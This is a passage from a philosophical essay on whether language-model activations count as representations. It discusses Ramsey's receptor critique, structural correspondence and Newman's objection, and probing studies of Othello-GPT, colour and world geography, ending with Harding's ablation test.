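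Ramsey thought Dretske gave the best defence of receptors as representations. Dretske agreed that merely indicating something is too common to count as representing it. He added that a state represents a condition only if it has the *function* of indicating that condition. The metal strip in a thermostat has this function because a designer put it there to track the temperature. Animals have no designer, so Dretske appealed to learning to explain how their internal states get this function.

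Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a tone is sounding. Before training, one of its brain states already responds to the tone but doesn't make the rat press the lever. Presses that follow this state tend to bring food, so learning strengthens the link between the state and the movement. Learning would not have linked the movement to a state unrelated to the tone, because presses that followed such a state would not have brought food as reliably. The state therefore causes the movement *because* it indicates the tone. From then on, according to Dretske, it has the function of indicating the tone, and it misrepresents if some other sound sets it off.

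This account would suit neural networks well because training increases the influence of states that carry useful information about the right answer. The "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT plausibly came to affect its predictions in this way.

Ramsey replies that the firing pin still qualifies. A gunmaker puts the pin where it is because its movement depends on the trigger, but that does not make the pin a representation. Learning may explain how a state got its place in a causal chain, but the state may still act only as a relay. Dretske could object that the pin gets its function from the gunmaker, whereas the rat's brain state has a function of its own. That would exclude the pin, but only because of where its function came from, and Ramsey is asking what the state does.

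Ramsey's reply does seem to leave Dretske with a standard of correctness, but something can fail to meet such a standard without misrepresenting anything. A firing pin that sticks, for example, has failed to do what it is for, yet nobody would call that a false report about the trigger. We can count an error as misrepresentation rather than malfunction only if we already have a reason to think the state represents something.

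### What a probe result amounts to

A probe shows that a pattern covaries with some property. If nothing else is known about the pattern, it is at best what Ramsey calls a receptor, and it may not even be a relay, since the network may never use it. A successful intervention shows that the pattern affects the output, but that isn't enough to make it a representation, since a gun's firing pin also affects whether the gun fires without representing anything.

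Ramsey had this worry about neural networks in the mid-1980s, when he was a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers were developing connectionist models. He kept asking them how the units inside a network functioned as representations, and the researchers would often shrug and reply, "what else could they be doing?" He eventually concluded that the so-called representations in these models were mostly receptors or tacit representations, and that neither should be called a representation.

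This conclusion may not apply to every network. According to Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Ramsey's argument was mainly about three-layer networks that sort inputs into categories. Ramsey was right about these networks, which label inputs without simulating anything, but wrong to generalise, because some other networks do seem to simulate processes outside them.

In Othello-GPT, the state that marks E6 as "mine" depends on the moves so far and influences the prediction of the next one. Taken alone, it could be just a causal relay between the two. The argument that it is more than that has to rest on how the states for different squares work together, because whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of discs. The successful edits on impossible boards make it more plausible that the network uses the squares in combination, but they don't yet show that it uses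 them as a player uses a board.

### A job description that can be checked

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski turned the idea of an S-representation into a list of conditions based on the way people use maps. Facchin explains them with a map of Europe:

1. **Structural correspondence.** Each dot or patch of colour stands for one city, country or sea, and the relations among the marks match the relations among the places.
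2. **Action guidance.** Travellers use the map to choose their route, and they do better with a map that matches Europe more closely.
3. **Detachability.** The map still represents Europe when nothing in Europe is acting on it, so travellers can plan a trip before they leave home.
4. **Detectable error.** If the map keeps leading travellers astray, they can find out that it is wrong and look for another way to navigate.

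Researchers can test for correspondence and action guidance by measuring and altering activations. It is less clear how detachability applies to a language model, whose states are normally responses to text it has just received. Othello-GPT, for example, receives only a list of moves and no signal from any board. If its states represent a board, they are always detached from it, but if they represent the list of moves, they might not be detached at all. Whether the states are detached therefore depends on what they represent, which the detachability condition alone doesn't determine.

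Detachment can also mean independence from a particular action. Ward (2026) argues that a directive state, which guides what a system does, is a representation only if it can occur without producing a particular behaviour. A state that always triggered the same movement would not qualify. By this standard, a state in a network that only raised the probability of one particular word would look more like a trigger than an instruction.

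Detectable error is harder still, because the network itself must be able to detect the error. Researchers can tell when the decoded board is wrong because they know the true position in an Othello game, but their knowledge doesn't give the network a way to tell. The layer that undid one of Li and colleagues' edits probably just recomputed the colour from the earlier moves, rather than detecting a mistake and correcting it. To show that the network detected an error, researchers would have to find a part of it that responds to a mismatch between the decoded board and something else.

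The condition may be too strict. Ramsey's own example seems to fail it, since a car that hits a wall can't discover that its grooved card is wrong. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, quotes a shorter list of conditions from Lee and Calder, which he takes to summarise a broad consensus. The system must have a task, the outcome must depend on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. The grooved card meets all three conditions. Denying that a network has an S-representation because it can't detect its own errors therefore relies on a condition that many defenders of S-representations don't impose.

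### Is it a difference of kind?

Ramsey's verdicts depend on a real difference between receptors and S-representations, which Alex Morgan disputed in 2014. Some plants turn their leaves overnight towards where the sun will rise. An internal clock controls the movement, and its cycle matches the sun's. The clock seems to satisfy Ramsey's idea of an S-representation, but few people would credit a plant with a mind. Morgan also argued that ordinary receptors have the structure Ramsey reserved for S-representations. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, so the order of the readings preserves the order of the temperatures.

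Nirshberg and Shapiro later argued that indicators and structural representations differ only in degree. On that view, a two-position switch, a thermometer and a street map could all lie on one scale, ordered by how many relations each preserves.

Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended the distinction. They argued that a set of states must have the right structure and that the system must also exploit that structure. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees has readings in the same order as the temperatures, but the heating depends only on which side of 18 the reading falls. Shuffling the readings below 18 among themselves would leave the room just as warm, whereas shuffling the bends in the grooved card would send the car into a wall.

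In 2021 Facchin argued that structural representations don't meet the job-description challenge either. His argument starts from simple indicators, such as a garage-door sensor that detects whether something is in the way. If the sensor works, the sequence of its on and off states over an afternoon matches the sequence of cars coming and going, and the door opens and closes properly only because they match. A sensor whose states didn't match the traffic wouldn't be detecting it, so every indicator has a structural correspondence with its target and depends on that correspondence to work. Facchin added that some indicators can also detach from their targets and allow error to be detected, so they meet every condition on Gładziejewski's list. If indicators aren't representations, meeting those conditions can't be enough to make something a representation.

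In the later paper on maps and simulations, Facchin withdrew part of this argument. He now thinks the participants used "structural representation" in at least four different senses, usually without realising it.

| Sense | What matches the target | Example | Do indicators qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The parts of a single vehicle | A map of Europe | No |
| Structural simulation | The steps of a computation | A program that subtracts sales from a shop's stock | No |
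| Structural space | The range of states a device can be in | The possible readings of a thermometer | Only graded ones |
| Structural dynamics | The order and timing of a device's states | A garage-door sensor over an afternoon | Yes, all of them |

According to Facchin, Ramsey was talking about simulations, while Morgan replied about spaces or possibly dynamics. In 2021 Facchin showed that indicators have structural dynamics, but he wrongly concluded that they can be structural maps. A garage-door sensor in the "on" state, for example, has no parts that match the parts of a car. Facchin also agrees with Sprevak that Ramsey's input-output representations are not really separate from simulations.

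Facchin's distinctions remove much of the disagreement. Ramsey can keep his contrast if he means maps or simulations, and Morgan is right that many receptors have an orderly range of states. But the distinctions don't settle whether a structural space can do a representational job when a later process uses the order among its states. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's answer seems better here because it depends on what the system does with the structure.

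Mallory makes a similar demand of language models. A relation between vehicles can represent a relation between things only if the network contains operations that exploit the relation between the vehicles. Attention heads have a suitable operation, since they compare vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Mallory contrasts them with older recurrent networks, which compress the text read so far into one vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. So one kind of network might use an orderly arrangement of vectors that another kind would leave unused.

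The two earlier experiments also seem to fall under different senses. One activation vector in Othello-GPT holds the state of all 64 squares at once, which makes it a candidate for a structural map. The fruit grid depends on the relative positions of different fruits' vectors, so it is closer to a structural space. Evidence that the Othello-GPT vector is a map would not show that the fruit grid is also a map.

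### Representation and look-up

Researchers who work on language models often contrast representation with something else, namely looking up stored answers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether these networks ever do more than that. He shares Ramsey's complaint that machine learning applies the word "representation" too broadly, and he proposes conditions that are meant to be stricter. An internal state represents a feature if:

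- it carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings; and
- the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Unlike Harding, Yetman does not require that the state be able to misrepresent. He points out that a driver who keeps to the highways can do well with a map of Toronto that is wrong about all the other streets, while a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. These examples show that a representation's accuracy doesn't settle whether its user succeeds, but not that a representation could be incapable of error, since the map of Toronto is still wrong about the other streets.

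A look-up table pairs inputs with outputs and can only retrieve the outputs it contains. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, can't give the answer to 13 × 12. To find out whether a network relies on such a table, researchers test it on inputs unlike those in its training data. Yetman cites the Othello network trained without any games that open with C5, and a 2022 study of colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick.

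Researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired a colour's name with its RGB code, the three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the colour range, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole set, so that every name had a different code but the colours kept the same distances and directions from each other. The model can hardly have memorised these new pairings, yet it scored 36%. When the researchers assigned the codes at random, which also destroyed the relations among the colours, it scored 13%. This suggests that the model used those relations. Yetman regards such tests as strong evidence against a plain look-up table, but not as proof of representation.

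One objection is that a network might rely on approximate look-up. Imagine a translation program that sorts English words by the letter pairs they contain. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. Given "kitty" for the first time, it outputs *chaton* because "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". So it can handle a new word without any information about what cats are. Yetman replies that the program has stored representations of features of its input, here letter pairs, so the objection describes one way representation might work.

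Ramsey would probably not accept this reply. A category that responds to certain letter pairs and passes on a French word is a good example of what he calls a receptor. The same difficulty affects Yetman's conditions more generally. A firing pin seems to satisfy all of them, because it isn't a look-up table, it carries information about the trigger, the gun's firing depends on it, it works in the rain as well as the sun, and it is part of the mechanism. Ruling out look-up therefore doesn't rule out a relay, and good performance on new inputs can't meet Ramsey's challenge by itself.

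Yetman could answer by setting a stricter standard for "robust". He borrows Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. The physical causes of its movements differ each time, but a single explanation covers them all if the squirrel represents both the feeder as its goal and the layout of the surrounding garden. With a firing pin, the physical explanation is the same every time, and adding a representation of the trigger doesn't simplify it. The results with rotated colours are some evidence that a language model can be more like the squirrel, because a single assumption, that it tracks relations among colours, explains its success with both sets of codes.

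## Testing for structural correspondence

When Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour codes, every code changed but the relations among the colours stayed the same, and the language model did about as well as before. Resemblance theories explain representation in terms of relations of this kind. To test for them inside a network, a researcher has to say which relation among the activations should match which relation in the world, and how closely.

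### Four towns on a road

Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres. When a language model reads their names, its activations have the values 0, 2, 5 and 9 along some axis. A **structural correspondence** maps internal states to external items in a way that preserves relations. More exactly, let *f* be the mapping, *R* a relation among the states and *S* a relation among the items. Then *f* preserves the relation if, for any two states *v*₁ and *v*₂,

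*R*(*v*₁, *v*₂) ⇒ *S*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

A mapping that does this is a **homomorphism**. Two states can stand for one item, as the vectors for "New York" and "the Big Apple" might, and some items can have no state. An **isomorphism** is stricter. It pairs states and items one to one with none left over, and the relation must hold among the states exactly when it holds among the items.

If *R* is "has a higher value than" and *S* is "lies further along the road than", the four activations and the four towns are isomorphic. A more demanding relation breaks the match. On the road, A and C are closer together than C and D, but in the activations they are further apart:

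| Pair | Road distance (km) | Rank | Activation distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B–D | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| A–D | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Most real cases are approximate like this, so researchers need a measure of how good the match is. A common choice is the rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

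where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here *n* is 6 and only two pairs are out of place, by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. A score of 1 would mean that the two lists put the pairs in the same order, and −1 that they put them in opposite orders.

This method is called **representational similarity analysis**. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it to neuroscience in 2008 to compare things measured in different units. It compares one set of distances with another, so researchers don't need to train a probe to convert activations into kilometres.

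The same four activations therefore preserve the order of the towns perfectly, the ranking of the distances almost perfectly, and the distances rather badly, since a kilometre corresponds to anywhere from one to two units of activation. Someone relying on the activations could say which town comes after B, but would wrongly say that C is nearer to D than to A. The claim that the network preserves the structure of the road is incomplete unless it specifies which relation is preserved.

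The example also shows that a high score means little with so few items. There are 24 ways to pair four values with four towns. Only the original pairing reaches 0.94, but a pairing chosen at random would be the original one about 4% of the time.

### How the idea developed

In 1991 Chris Swoyer argued that shared structure matters because it allows *surrogative reasoning*, in which someone reasons about a representation and applies the conclusion to the thing it represents. In 1996 Robert Cummins made isomorphism central to his account of content. In 2004 Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie proposed a weaker condition, that a system of vehicles shares a pattern of relations with the things it represents. On their view, this match is usually looser than an isomorphism, and a vehicle need not share any property with its target.

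Nicholas Shea's definition of structural representation, quoted in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, adds the condition that a relation on the vehicles must itself *represent* a relation on the entities. In the towns example, the gap between two activations must represent the distance between the two towns, not just match it.

Artiga (2026) lists Swoyer, O'Brien and Opie, and Shea among the defenders of the broad view that exploiting such a correspondence helps make a mechanism a clear case of representation. He also cites Gualtiero Piccinini's 2018 remark that a consensus was emerging around structural accounts. That remark may overstate the agreement, since Facchin found the participants using "structural representation" in four different senses.

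### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. If Russell were right, we would know almost nothing about that world, because any collection of things has every structure that a collection of its size can have.

We can see why by shuffling the labels of the four towns, so that A has the value 5, B has 0, C has 9 and D has 2. The rank correlation drops to −0.66. But in logic a relation is just a list of which things are related to which, so we can make up a new one. We put the activation values in the order 5, 0, 9, 2 and stipulate that 5 and 0 are one unit "apart", 0 and 9 two units, and 9 and 2 four units. We find the other distances by adding along the list. A and D are now 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units apart, and all six distances match the road exactly, so the correlation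 is 1, higher than before the shuffle.

The trick works for any shuffle, and would work for four random numbers. If all relations are allowed, a structural correspondence between the activations and the road requires only a different activation for each place on the road.

As a practical defence, experimenters can choose the pairing and the measure of distance before they look at the data, so that the match can fail, as it did at −0.66. They can also shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels match as well as the real ones. This deals with coincidence, but it doesn't explain why the chosen measure is the right one for the network.

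Philosophers often reply by restricting the relations to ones the system can respond to. A later layer can easily compute the difference between two activation values, but it is unlikely to follow the list 5, 0, 9, 2. Søgaard (2025) defends language models in this way in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. He points out that the distance between their vectors has a fixed measure, cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them, so a match with something outside the model is not trivial.

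That is a good answer to the made-up relation, but it leaves two gaps. First, whether a network responds to cosine distance has to be tested. Attention heads multiply vectors by learned weights before comparing them, so different heads in effect measure different distances. Second, a fixed relation inside the network can match more than one relation outside it. The values 0, 2, 5 and 9 match the road fairly well, but they match four events in 1900, 1902, 1905 and 1909 perfectly. Søgaard also asks that the relations be interpretable, meaning that a fair share of them match recognisable dimensions such as distance in space or time. This excludes contrived relations, but it does not decide between the road and the dates, because both meet the requirement.

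Søgaard adds that world models are homomorphisms at best, and so don't inherit the problems of isomorphisms. This doesn't seem to help, because a homomorphism has weaker conditions than an isomorphism and so should be easier to contrive.

The remaining reply is to require use, counting a correspondence only if the system's success depends on it. If a network answers questions about the road and does worse when its match with the road gets worse, this requirement rules out the events of 1900 to 1909. Defenders of this reply still have to say what counts as success, and what to conclude when two outside structures are so similar that either could explain the success.

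It also raises the question of what the correspondence itself contributes. Ruth Millikan's theory is usually classed as use-based, but it also requires an isomorphism between representations and the world, and appeals to function mainly to explain error. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea asks whether those isomorphisms explain anything substantive. If use alone separates real correspondences from contrived ones, resemblance theorists must answer the same question, or their theory will start to look like a use-based one.

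### Sixty-four separate readings

The Othello probes provide less evidence about structure than one might expect. Each probe decodes the state of a single square, without comparing it to any other. The probes would work equally well if the network stored E6 and its neighbour E7 in directions as unrelated as those for E6 and the far corner A1. The 64 outputs show the layout of the board because a researcher arranges them in an eight-by-eight grid.

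The probes establish 64 indicators. The states of each one don't even form a scale, as a thermometer's readings do, because "mine", "yours" and "empty" have no order.

If the directions for different squares are roughly independent, two positions that differ on many squares will lie further apart along those directions than two positions that differ on one. Distances between activation vectors therefore preserve one kind of relation among whole positions. But a row of 64 light switches would preserve the same relation without encoding which squares are neighbours.

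To test for the board's own structure, a researcher could compare the probe directions for all 2,016 pairs of squares and check whether closer squares have more similar directions. Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the grid even in the weights of probes trained on a random network, so the pattern would have to be stronger in the trained network than in an untrained one. The test would also have to control for disc ownership, because neighbouring discs probably tend to belong to the same player, which could make their probes similar whatever the network does.

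A harder test would be to use 48 of the squares to learn how a square's coordinates predict its direction, then check whether the directions predicted for the other 16 can be used to decode the state of those squares. Success would be hard to explain unless the directions followed the layout of the board. However, distance may not be the most relevant relation. A move in Othello captures discs along a line, so legal play depends more on which squares share a line than on which are close together.

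The fruit experiment is better designed for this purpose, because its probe works on pairs of fruits and so tests a relation directly.

### The colour study

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first careful tests of structural correspondence in language models, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*. They asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. Colour suits the question because scientists have a standard map of it, CIELAB, on which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The map has three axes: lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow.

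The researchers used an existing survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. They calculated the average position in CIELAB of the chips that people gave each name, and kept the 18 most common names. For each name, they also averaged a model's activation vectors over 366 simple sentences, built on patterns such as "the [object] is [colour]", with the same objects for every colour. They then compared how similar the 153 pairs of names were in CIELAB with how similar they were in the model's activations.

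They measured the match with Kendall's τ, the proportion of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the proportion on which they disagree. The four towns would score 0.87, because the road and the activations agree on 14 of 15 comparisons. The language model BERT scored 0.24 at its best layer and 0.19 on average across layers, and another model, ELECTRA, scored 0.23 and 0.16. A τ of 0.24 means that the rankings agree on roughly 62% of comparisons. The match is loose but real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

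Simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.23, and a table of which words occur within three words of each other scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the colour space "markedly better" than simple co-occurrence statistics. The scores for BERT and ELECTRA support this conclusion when compared with the co-occurrence table's score, but hardly when compared with fastText's.

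They also trained a linear probe to predict a chip's CIELAB position from the activations, and these results look much more impressive. They measured the probe's selectivity, which is the share of variation it explains minus the share it explains when each chip is assigned another chip's colour. BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods.

But this test seems to provide little evidence about structure. Chips have no activation vectors of their own, so the researchers gave each chip a weighted average of the vectors for the words people had used for it. There were only 18 words, and a linear map can send 18 independent vectors to any 18 colours, however the vectors are arranged. Once fitted to "green" and "blue", the map can place an unseen greenish-blue chip between them, even if the word vectors have no colour-like arrangement. Giving the words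 random vectors and measuring how far the score fell would expose this problem, but swapping the chips' colours at random would not. The figure of 0.24 is therefore better evidence of a correspondence than the figure of 0.76, even though it is lower.

How well a word fitted the colour space varied with how people use it. Words fitted worse if they often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better if they describe many different kinds of thing. Words for warm colours fitted better than words for cool ones.

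### The map of the world

Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected the names of places across the world, in the United States and in New York City, along with the names of historical figures, titles of works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They ran each one through models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and saved the activations for its last token. Other organisations had already trained the language models, and Gurnee and Tegmark trained only the probes. Williams mistakenly describes the experiment as if they had trained the language models on a special dataset of dates and locations, which would make the result much less surprising.

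A linear probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of each place, or the date of each person, work or headline. They measured its success on new names by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. For the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the results were:

| Names | Number | *R*², linear probe | *R*², non-linear probe | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block held out |
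|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Non-linear probes performed little better than linear ones, and results improved with model size. Earlier researchers had recovered rough geography from word statistics, but only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. A map of nearly 40,000 places is therefore a considerable advance.

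A single probe for all places tests relations, unlike the 64 Othello probes. If its predictions are accurate, places that are close together on the ground are close together on the probe's map. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it could still mislead if the model had no map, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, such as "is in France". A probe could learn to multiply each feature by the latitude of that country's centre and add up the results. It would put every French town at the latitude of France's centre and score well, but all the geography would have come from the probe.

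To check for this, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and then tested the probe on places in that country. A probe that had only memorised the countries' positions would be unable to locate them. The last two columns of the table show the results as a *proximity error*, the proportion of places that the probe puts closer to a target's true position than it puts the target itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. For world places the error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below chance. For New York, where they removed one borough at a time, it rose to 0.433, which is close to chance. The error for dates hardly changed when they removed a century or a decade.

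In plots of the held-out countries, the probe tended to put a country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong place on the map. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. When they restricted the probe to the main directions of variation in the activations, it needed far fewer of them to get the order of places approximately right than to get their coordinates right, which suggests the same thing. As with the four towns, the model seems to preserve some relations better than others.

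They don't claim to have ruled out yes-or-no features, because the model could have a hierarchy of them. If it had a feature for "is in Scandinavia", a probe trained without Sweden could still place Swedish towns roughly right by using Norway and Denmark. But such a hierarchy might not be a rival to structural correspondence. With enough overlapping regions, two nearby places would share more features than two distant ones, so the features together would preserve nearness and form a coarse map.

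Some individual neurons also respond to location or date. In the smallest Llama-2 model, fixing one such neuron at different values changed which decade the model predicted when it completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". So at least one part of this arrangement affects the output, but this doesn't show that correct answers depend on the match with history.

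The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded sharply to the study in *muddles about models*. He had little doubt about the results, but argued that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models", and that finding that something correlates with space doesn't show that it represents space. His objection to the inference is fair, though "correlation" understates a result in which thousands of places keep their relative positions. Gurnee and Tegmark claim only to have found "basic ingredients" of a world model, and agree that an arrangement of places and dates is not itself a causal model.

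### Circles and curves

Latitude fits on a straight line, but longitude doesn't quite, because it wraps around at the 180° meridian. Two neighbouring islands on either side of that meridian have longitudes at opposite ends of the scale, so a linear probe for longitude has to place them far apart.

The days of the week show how misleading this can be. Suppose a network arranges them in a perfect circle, so that day *k* has the two activation values

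(cos 2π*k*/7, sin 2π*k*/7)

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, which preserves the fact that Sunday is next to Monday. A researcher who thinks of the week as a line trains a linear probe to predict the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. The best fit has a respectable-looking *R*² of 0.66, but it predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday, and its lowest prediction is 1.75, for Tuesday. The researcher tested for a linear order but should have tested for the week's cyclic order, which the network matches exactly.

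Networks do contain arrangements of this sort. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three medium-sized models place whole numbers on something like a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Height along the helix gives the size of the number, and the position around it repeats at regular intervals, such as every ten. The arrangement therefore preserves both the order of the numbers and the similarity between numbers with the same last digit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, described a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks how many characters the current line already contains.

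These results are encouraging for resemblance theories, because a circle matches the structure of the week better than seven unrelated indicators do. They also complicate Søgaard's claim that the relation inside a network is fixed. If a curve bends back on itself, two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Which distance matters depends on how later layers use the curve.

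### Does the match give words a meaning?

Søgaard thinks that structural correspondences like these can give language models *referential* semantics, which concerns how words relate to the world. He distinguishes this from *inferential* semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other. Many people grant that language models have inferential semantics but deny that they have referential semantics, arguing that the models have only encountered text.

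He says the way the vectors are organised resembles the way dogs, cats and cars are organised, even though no single vector resembles a dog. His main evidence is that researchers can line up the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary, using only the shape of each set, and then translate words between them. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among pieces of text. Other researchers have found simple linear maps from a language model's vectors to those of image-recognition models and to recordings of brain activity.

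The translation argument has a weakness, because English and German speakers use their words in similar ways, so two models that captured only the patterns of usage in each language might still have similar shapes. The match with image models is better evidence, since pictures are not patterns of word use. Even with this evidence, Søgaard claims only what he calls *weak* referential semantics, in which words refer to a representation of the world, such as a set of image vectors, rather than to the world itself. He thinks structure may fix the meaning of colour words, but that proper names more naturally get their meaning from a chain of communication that leads back to whoever first used them.

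In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) list as one condition on representation that internal states mirror the structure of what they represent. They hold that studies of colour and direction show that language models meet this condition. The models probably do meet it as worded, at least approximately, but Newman's objection shows that the condition by itself is too easy to meet.

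Williams objects to inferring representation directly from correspondence, and names two other explanations that a researcher has to exclude. The match may be a coincidence, or the network's states may match one structure only because they match another, which is the one with real explanatory value. For example, a language model might track how people use colour words, and its states might resemble the colour space only because that usage resembles it.

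Shuffling the labels is a good test for coincidence, and the colour and space studies both have evidence against it. Shuffling can't test whether the vectors reflect word usage rather than colour, because it destroys both matches. That explanation is a serious one, since fastText learned its vectors from patterns of word use and fitted the colour space about as well as BERT did. Søgaard replies that language models rely on the relations among their vectors when they draw inferences, and that models whose structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases tend to perform better. Both claims are about how networks use a correspondence, so measuring the correspondence alone can't settle them.

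## Testing whether the network uses the correspondence

A network's activations can match the world without that match affecting what the network does. Drawing on Nicholas Shea's work, Williams proposes two tests for whether the network uses the match. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. The second, *success relevance*, is whether the system does better at its task the more closely that relation matches the relation in the world. A correspondence that passes both tests is called an **exploited correspondence**.

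Shea gives an example that fails the first test. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone pairs the neurons in a person's brain with things around her so that the neurons' shades preserve some relation among those things. The shades don't represent that relation, because it is very unlikely that anything in the brain responds to differences in colour between neurons.

Williams's frog example fails the second condition. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain may well respond to the distances between its own activity patterns when it processes what the frog sees. But the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved and the distances no longer matched.

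Place cells in the rat's hippocampus seem to pass both. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places strongly excite each other. In several models of route planning, the brain runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. If the models are right, the rat's choice of route depends on the connections between cells, and the route is good only if those connections match the layout of the surroundings.

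The first test requires more than changing an activation and watching the output. Williams points out that a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues traced the effects of changing particular activations but did not examine relations *between* activations. In the example of the four towns on a road, the activations were 0, 2, 5 and 9. One network might have a later layer that subtracts one value from another to work out which towns are close together. Another might have a separate rule for each value, such as "9 means D". Changing D's value from 9 to 5 would disrupt both networks' answers, but adding 10 to all four values would tell the networks apart. The differences stay the same, so the first network should answer as before, but the second has no rule for 19.

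### Can a resemblance cause anything?

The second test assumes that the closeness of a match can affect success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defended this assumption in 2017 with a widely held account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The degree of resemblance can be changed. If a rat's internal map of a maze becomes less accurate and the rat then gets lost more often, the resemblance between map and maze was one of the causes of its earlier success.

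An obvious objection is that only a representational vehicle's intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of the outside world, can cause anything. For example, the grooved card that steers the car would turn the wheels the same way in an empty field.

The objection is right about how the wheels turn, but not about why the car gets through its course. If we move the walls but keep the same card, the wheels turn just as they did before and the car crashes. If we then cut a new card to fit the new course, the car gets through again. The successful runs share a match between groove and course, not a particular shape of groove. Similarly, we explain why a key opens a door by its fit with the lock.

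A critic could reply that "the match" only summarizes two separate facts, the shape of the groove and the shape of the course. That seems correct for a single run, but the summary lets us predict which cards will work on which courses, so it belongs in an explanation of success. Resemblance theorists should therefore not claim that a match with the world explains why a network outputs "Warsaw", since the network's activations are enough to explain that. The match could at most explain why "Warsaw" is a *good* answer, and what counts as good depends on what training rewarded.

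### Harding's procedure

Harding's experimental test of use is to reduce the information that an activation vector carries about a property, leave everything else in the vector unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so probes again stand in for them.

Suppose a language model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and we want to know whether it uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The procedure has four steps:

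1. **Choose the probes.** Train several successful probes for grammatical number that are plausible stand-ins for the later layers. Harding suggests that they should normally be linear, and no larger than they need to be.
2. **Meet the *ablate* condition.** Edit the activation vector *h* so that every one of these probes becomes less certain. If *g*(*h*) is the set of probabilities that a probe gives and *a*(*h*) is the edited vector, this means that *H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)), where *H* is entropy. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If the edit brings it down to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit.
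3. **Meet the *control* condition.** Train probes for other properties, such as the tense of the verb, and check that the edit hardly changes their answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a tense probe goes from 90% "present" to 88%, the divergence is about 0.003 bits. If it goes to 50%, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.
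4. **Check the output.** Run the rest of the network on the edited vector and see whether its output gets worse *in the expected way*.

A worse output doesn't by itself show that an edit removed the intended information. Harding credits a referee with the example of a model that gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit removed information about number, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead gave 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output would be worse, but the edit would have changed the tense and not the number.

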